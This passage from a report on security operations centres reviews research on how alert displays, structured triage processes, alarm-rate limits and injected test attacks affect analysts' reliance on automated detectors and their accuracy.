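Mercado, Rupp, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent that recommended two plans for each mission. The agent's advice was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent. When the display covered more of the model's levels, participants made better decisions and trusted the agent more, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. A detector that has no data about a software update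 makes similar mistakes, but an analyst often has to find the missing information, which the participants were given.

### Asking for a judgement first

An analyst who sees "harmless" before the evidence may look mainly for reasons to agree. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to prevent this in *To Trust or to Think*. In their experiment, 199 people chose ingredients to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. In one design, they answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, the suggestion appeared only after a delay, and in the third, only if they asked for it.

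These designs, called cognitive forcing, significantly reduced over-reliance compared with two displays that showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. They helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than people who don't. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a SOC that asks its analysts which display they prefer could end up with the one that reduces over-reliance least.

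Cognitive forcing can make experts rely on AI too little. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-ray images with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Recording an answer first did not slow them down. Singh and colleagues also warn that cognitive forcing can cause under-reliance, particularly among experienced analysts who may already distrust AI.

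Hiding a verdict is also harder in a SOC than in an experiment. Every alert shows that a detector found something suspicious, and its position in a ranked queue shows the priority the system gave it. An analyst's first judgement is therefore most useful when a second system has assessed the alert and is about to recommend closing it, provided that the queue's order doesn't reveal that recommendation.

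### Detail on demand

Designers of information displays often show a summary first and let people open the details when they need them. For svc-backup, the card could show the events, the evidence and the next check, and link to the decoded script and full logs.

The best-known risk is that people don't open the details, but opening them can also cause problems. Singh and colleagues report that when participants could switch from ContextBuddy's selection to all the information, the selection stopped helping them with attacks the underlying classifier had judged harmless. Twelve of 13 participants classified these alerts correctly with the selection alone, but only eight did when they could switch. They also rated the mental effort highest with the switch. Tiredness may explain part of this, so the result justifies being careful with links but doesn't rule them out.

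Rajhans's hybrid display did better than a rationale alone, but it added a confidence bar and also made the text fold out, so the folding may not have caused the improvement.

### A structured process for junior analysts

Kersten and colleagues have done the most direct work on what a first-tier analyst should look at and in what order. For their 2023 experiment, three senior staff at a commercial SOC in Eindhoven agreed on a 13-step process. Its four stages cover relevance, other alerts, context and evidence of an attack. The steps include checking how specific and how old the rule is, and how often the alert has fired before. None of the steps prescribes a decision.

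Kersten and colleagues recruited ten analysts who were joining the SOC as interns. Five followed the process and five worked in their own way. Each analysed 80 alerts from a pool of 200, of which 178 came from a real customer's network and 22 from recorded attacks the researchers had injected. A senior analyst had decided which alerts in a sample of 50 deserved escalation, and two analysts from each group judged every alert in the sample.

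| Correct judgements | With the process | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that deserved escalation | 39 of 44 (89%) | 29 of 44 (66%) |
| Alerts that did not | 53 of 56 (95%) | 53 of 56 (95%) |
| All alerts | 92 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

The improvement came entirely from the most important alerts. The "2.5 times" mentioned at the start of the report is the increase in the odds that analysts were correct, from about 4.6 (82 to 18) to 11.5 (92 to 8). The share of correct answers rose from 82% to 92%.

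The analysts' notes suggest why the process helped. Analysts without it often dismissed an alert after a single observation. One closed an alert about a connection to an attacker's control server because the connection had only ten packets, which was "below 50". The SOC had no such limit for this kind of alert, and the researchers later learned that the limit is relevant to password guessing. An analyst who followed the process wrote that alerts of another kind were "never interesting for us", but escalated one after connecting it with a second suspicious alert.

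The experiment was not randomised. The first five recruits used the process and received extra training in it, while the next five served as the comparison group. The comparison group could have been weaker, or the training could have helped more than the process itself. Still, everyone who used the process got 18 or 19 of their 20 judgements right, and nobody in the other group got more than 18. All the injected attacks involved malware, and Kersten and colleagues did not study how the process affected speed.

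### Turning the process into a tool

Analysts may stop following a written process when nobody is watching, so the Eindhoven researchers built the four stages into the SOC's console. The tool has a tab for each stage, with boxes for notes and a light that turns green when the analyst ticks off every step. It fills in the age and specificity of the rule and prepares searches for the alert's history and related logs.

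Kersten and colleagues tested 57 cybersecurity students to see whether the tool improved their accuracy, and used the results from 54. They randomly assigned the students to two groups and trained both groups to follow the process, so the experiment measures what the tool adds to that training. The students had 75 minutes to analyse three alerts.

| Alert | Correct with the tool (of 24) | Correct without it (of 30) |
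|---|---|---|
| Failed scan | 21 (88%) | 23 (77%) |
| Malware contacting its control server | 16 (67%) | 25 (83%) |
| Web requests that resembled an attack | 15 (63%) | 11 (37%) |

Students with the tool did better on the two harmless alerts but worse on the real attack, the opposite of what a SOC that worries most about missed attacks would want. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the researchers estimate that a reliable test would need about 180 participants.

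Kersten and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the tool improves understanding. Students who used it gave slightly more correct reasons, with gains of 1.6 to 4.5 percentage points per alert. Of the eight who misjudged the attack with the tool, five had noticed that the attacker's connection succeeded, compared with one of the five who misjudged it without the tool. They suggest that students may have understood the event but not what this SOC considers worth escalating. That is possible, but the SOC would still miss the attack if an analyst understood the event and closed the alert. The tool did not slow students down, and they finished the easiest alert significantly faster with it.

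In the field study of how working analysts investigate, five analysts completed 400 investigations. About a year later, Kersten and colleagues gave the tool to four new recruits, who carried out 36 investigations covering 18 of the same alerts.

| Share of investigations that included | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the rule and machine | 53% | 100% |
| Other alerts | 48% | 89% |
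| Context, such as logs | 97% | 94% |
| Evidence about the attack | 58% | 86% |

The group with the tool investigated a larger proportion of attacks, which explains some of the increase, but the figures in the first two rows also rose when attacks and harmless alerts were analysed separately. For attacks, analysts with the tool needed significantly fewer actions, a median of 5.5 compared with 8 in the earlier group. For harmless alerts, they didn't need clearly fewer actions, and analysts sometimes kept searching after they had enough evidence to close the alert. The study doesn't report whether their decisions were more accurate.

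So the process is better supported on accuracy and the tool on thoroughness, but nobody has shown that working analysts make better decisions with the tool.

### Grading the principles

The grades below record who took part in the tests, which is different from whether a principle worked.

| Principle | Proposed or tested by | Participants | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a structured triage process | Kersten and colleagues | Ten first-tier analysts | Tested on security operators |
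| Build the process into the console | Kersten and colleagues, Kersten and colleagues | Students for accuracy, analysts for thoroughness | Tested on security operators, but not for accuracy |
| Put details behind a link | Rajhans, Singh and colleagues | Analysts, students and other non-experts | Tested on security operators, with mixed results |
| Weigh several hypotheses | Miller, Le and colleagues | People judging house prices | Tested on others |
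| Show actions, reasons and expectations | Chen and colleagues, Mercado and colleagues | People directing unmanned vehicles | Tested on others |
| Ask for a judgement first | Buçinca and colleagues, Fogliato and colleagues | People choosing ingredients, veterinary radiologists | Tested on others |
| Offer a quick check | Vasconcelos and colleagues | People solving mazes | Tested on others |
| Place evidence above the verdict | Follows from evaluative AI and cognitive forcing | None | Argued only |

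The last principle is weaker than asking analysts for a judgement first, because they can skip to the verdict at the bottom of the card. The complete redesigned card is also "argued only", since elements that work separately may not work together.

### Limits on alarms per operator

Chemical plants also faced alarm overload after they replaced wired control panels with computers. An alarm on an old panel needed space and wiring, but an engineer could add one to a computer system by typing in a limit. Industry bodies responded with guidance such as the American standard ISA-18.2, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) and EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024).

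The usual alarm limits are per operator. According to ISA Interchange, the blog of the American body behind ISA-18.2, fewer than six alarms an hour is very likely to be acceptable, and about 12 is the most an operator can manage. These are long-term averages, often taken over a month. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering gives the equivalent daily figures as about 150 and 300.

An average alarm rate can hide periods when alarms arrive too fast, so the industry also defines an alarm flood. Under guidance from IChemE, the British chemical engineers' institution, a flood can begin when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and end when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. According to Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips*, operators can manage even ten alarms in ten minutes only briefly, and only if the alarms are simple. Emerson, which sells control systems,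 acknowledges that the suggested limits are based largely on the practical experience of companies on the standards committees.

The lower limit happens to fit a SOC quite well. The four analysts who first tried the Eindhoven tool took a median of ten minutes per alert, or six alerts an hour without a break. Thinking aloud probably slowed them down, but alerts that deserved escalation took a median of 16.5 minutes. At 12 alerts an hour, an analyst would have five minutes for each.

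However, the limit makes sense only for alerts that remain after a SOC has filtered and grouped them. IChemE defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act, and most security alerts don't meet that definition. At six alerts an hour per analyst, the Illinois supercomputing centre would have needed about 96 analysts on duty around the clock to handle the alerts left after automatic blocking, but its whole team had nine people. The limit should also vary with the kind of alert, since a failed scan takes far less time to handle than a possible break-in.

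During the break-in of November 2021, the Illinois centre's tool raised 1,069 alerts for one kind of login attempt. A console could use the flood rule to decide when to group such alerts. It could switch from one card per alert to one card per incident when more than ten alerts arrive in ten minutes, and switch back when the count falls below five. The gap between the thresholds would keep it from switching back and forth repeatedly.

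A limit on alerts can also be harmful if the SOC meets it by switching off rules. A plant's engineers can work out what happens when they remove an alarm, but a SOC may not learn for months that it has removed the only alert an intruder would have set off. The SOC therefore needs to measure missed attacks as well as alert volume.

### Test attacks in the queue

Airports measure how often screeners miss threats by inserting fictional ones into X-ray images, a practice called threat image projection. A message then shows the screener that the threat was fictional if she rejected the bag, or what she missed if she cleared it. The airport gets a record of her performance, and she sees threats often enough to keep expecting them.

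Laboratory research supports the second purpose. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) report that several attempts to correct the prevalence effect failed, but a short burst of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked. After the practice, people remained willing to report targets during a longer period when targets were rare and feedback was absent. A SOC could copy this with ten minutes of test cases at the start of a shift, without changing the live queue.

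Software for live tests already exists. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a tool that injects synthetic attacks into a SOC to measure its performance. In its experiment, students acted as analysts in one of two SOCs that differed only in how many irrelevant alerts they produced, and the method detected the difference. The Eindhoven researchers used the same tool in their experiments, replaying recorded attack traffic to the SOC's sensors. They changed the addresses to unused ones on the customer's network so that no real machine was attacked.

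Inserting a test attack is harder than inserting a picture, because the evidence has to be consistent wherever the analyst looks. One analyst in Eindhoven dismissed an inserted attack after finding that its control server was no longer active. An unused address could also reveal a test to anyone who looks it up in the inventory.

A SOC would also have to reveal that an alert is a test as soon as an analyst escalates it, before a colleague disconnects a working server. It should keep test alerts out of the data its filters learn from, or the filters may learn to recognise tests instead of attacks.

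The test results would be more useful for assessing teams than individuals. Suppose an analyst handles 40 alerts per shift and works 20 shifts a month. If one alert in 50 is a test, she sees 16 tests a month. If she catches 12, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Differences between analysts would therefore be mostly chance, and ranking analysts on them would give them a reason to escalate everything that might be a test.

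### Where the principles conflict

The redesigned card takes longer to read than a label and a score. An extra 20 seconds on each of 50 alerts adds about 17 minutes to an analyst's shift. The card can save that time on difficult alerts by replacing several searches, but most alerts are harmless, and the Eindhoven tool produced no clear saving on those. A SOC could show a shorter card for simple alerts. But if it used the detector's score to decide which alerts are simple, analysts would see the least evidence when the detector wrongly scored a dangerous alert as harmless. It would be safer to choose the card by the type of alert and the importance of the machine.

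Asking for a first judgement also takes time. At 30 seconds each, 50 judgements would take 25 minutes, or two and a half typical investigations. The radiologists lost no time overall, but they may not have faced a growing queue. The SOC could ask analysts for a first judgement only when the system is about to recommend closing an alert on an important machine. But analysts would soon notice that the question always precedes a "harmless" label, so the SOC would also have to ask it about some other alerts.

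Novices and experts may need different displays. The structured process and the tool have been tested only on students and junior analysts, and the ContextBuddy participants who did better with less information were not analysts. An experienced analyst might find 13 steps tedious and want the raw logs immediately. But separate layouts would make it harder for a junior analyst to hand a case to a senior one. A sensible compromise is to keep the rows in the same order for everyone and let experienced analysts choose which ones start open. The evidence against the system's verdict should always stay visible, because experts are susceptible to automation bias too.
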